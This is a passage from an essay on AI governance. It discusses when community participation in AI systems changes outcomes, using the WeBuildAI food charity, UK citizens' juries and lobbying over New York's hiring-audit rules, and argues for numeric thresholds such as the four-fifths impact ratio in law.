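There is some evidence that participation changes decisions. In the WeBuildAI project (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a simple model of their own priorities, such as need or distance. The system then used the models' outputs as votes on where each donation should go. The researchers found that this improved both food distribution and people's view of the process. The setting was favorable, however, because everyone wanted to feed people and the charity was willing to share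 control.

Ordinary people can also make difficult trade-offs when they have time. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, spent several days considering whether accuracy or explainability matters more in AI. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but considered explanations at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice. The UK's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their views in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. But authorities accept advice more easily than a demand to stop: Amsterdam removed age from its model when the Participation Council objected, but still went ahead with the model.

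Participation can also help those who already have influence. Anyone could comment on New York's draft rules, but employers and software companies had more to spend on lawyers. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of the public comments that found industry lobbying shaped the definition of the software covered and helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits.

Sherry Arnstein warned in 1969 that consultation without any transfer of power lets officials say they have considered all sides while only some people benefit. A company can hold workshops, make only cosmetic changes and still announce that it designed its system with the community. A simple test is whether the participants could have stopped the project or changed its purpose. An organisation that doesn't give them that power should at least have to publish and answer their objections, and it should consult them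 before it signs a contract.

Even giving the people affected real power wouldn't settle everything. They may disagree with each other, and a majority may be willing to burden a minority. The fictional company ValueMulch gave communities what they asked for, including the deaths of dissidents. Participation therefore works best within limits that protect people who lose the vote.

### Why the law still needs numbers

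Vague duties are hard to enforce. The comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems in New York because the law listed specific duties for employers, and researchers could see that a ratio above 1 was an error because the law defined the ratio. If a bank writes in its Article 27 assessment that the risk to self-employed people is "acceptable", a regulator can confirm that the bank addressed the risk but will struggle to prove its judgment wrong.

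Judgement can also be arbitrary. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Each underwriter could presumably have given sensible reasons for their price. Officials assessing risks to people's rights may well vary just as much, but this will go unnoticed unless someone gives two of them the same case and compares their answers.

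A law can use a number to decide who must explain themselves. For instance, it could require an employer whose impact ratio fell below 0.80 to defend its software publicly to an independent official with the power to stop its use. American law has traditionally used the four-fifths guideline similarly, to start an inquiry. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, and an employer with a ratio of 0.81 would avoid this requirement, so the official should also be able to demand an explanation when candidates complain.
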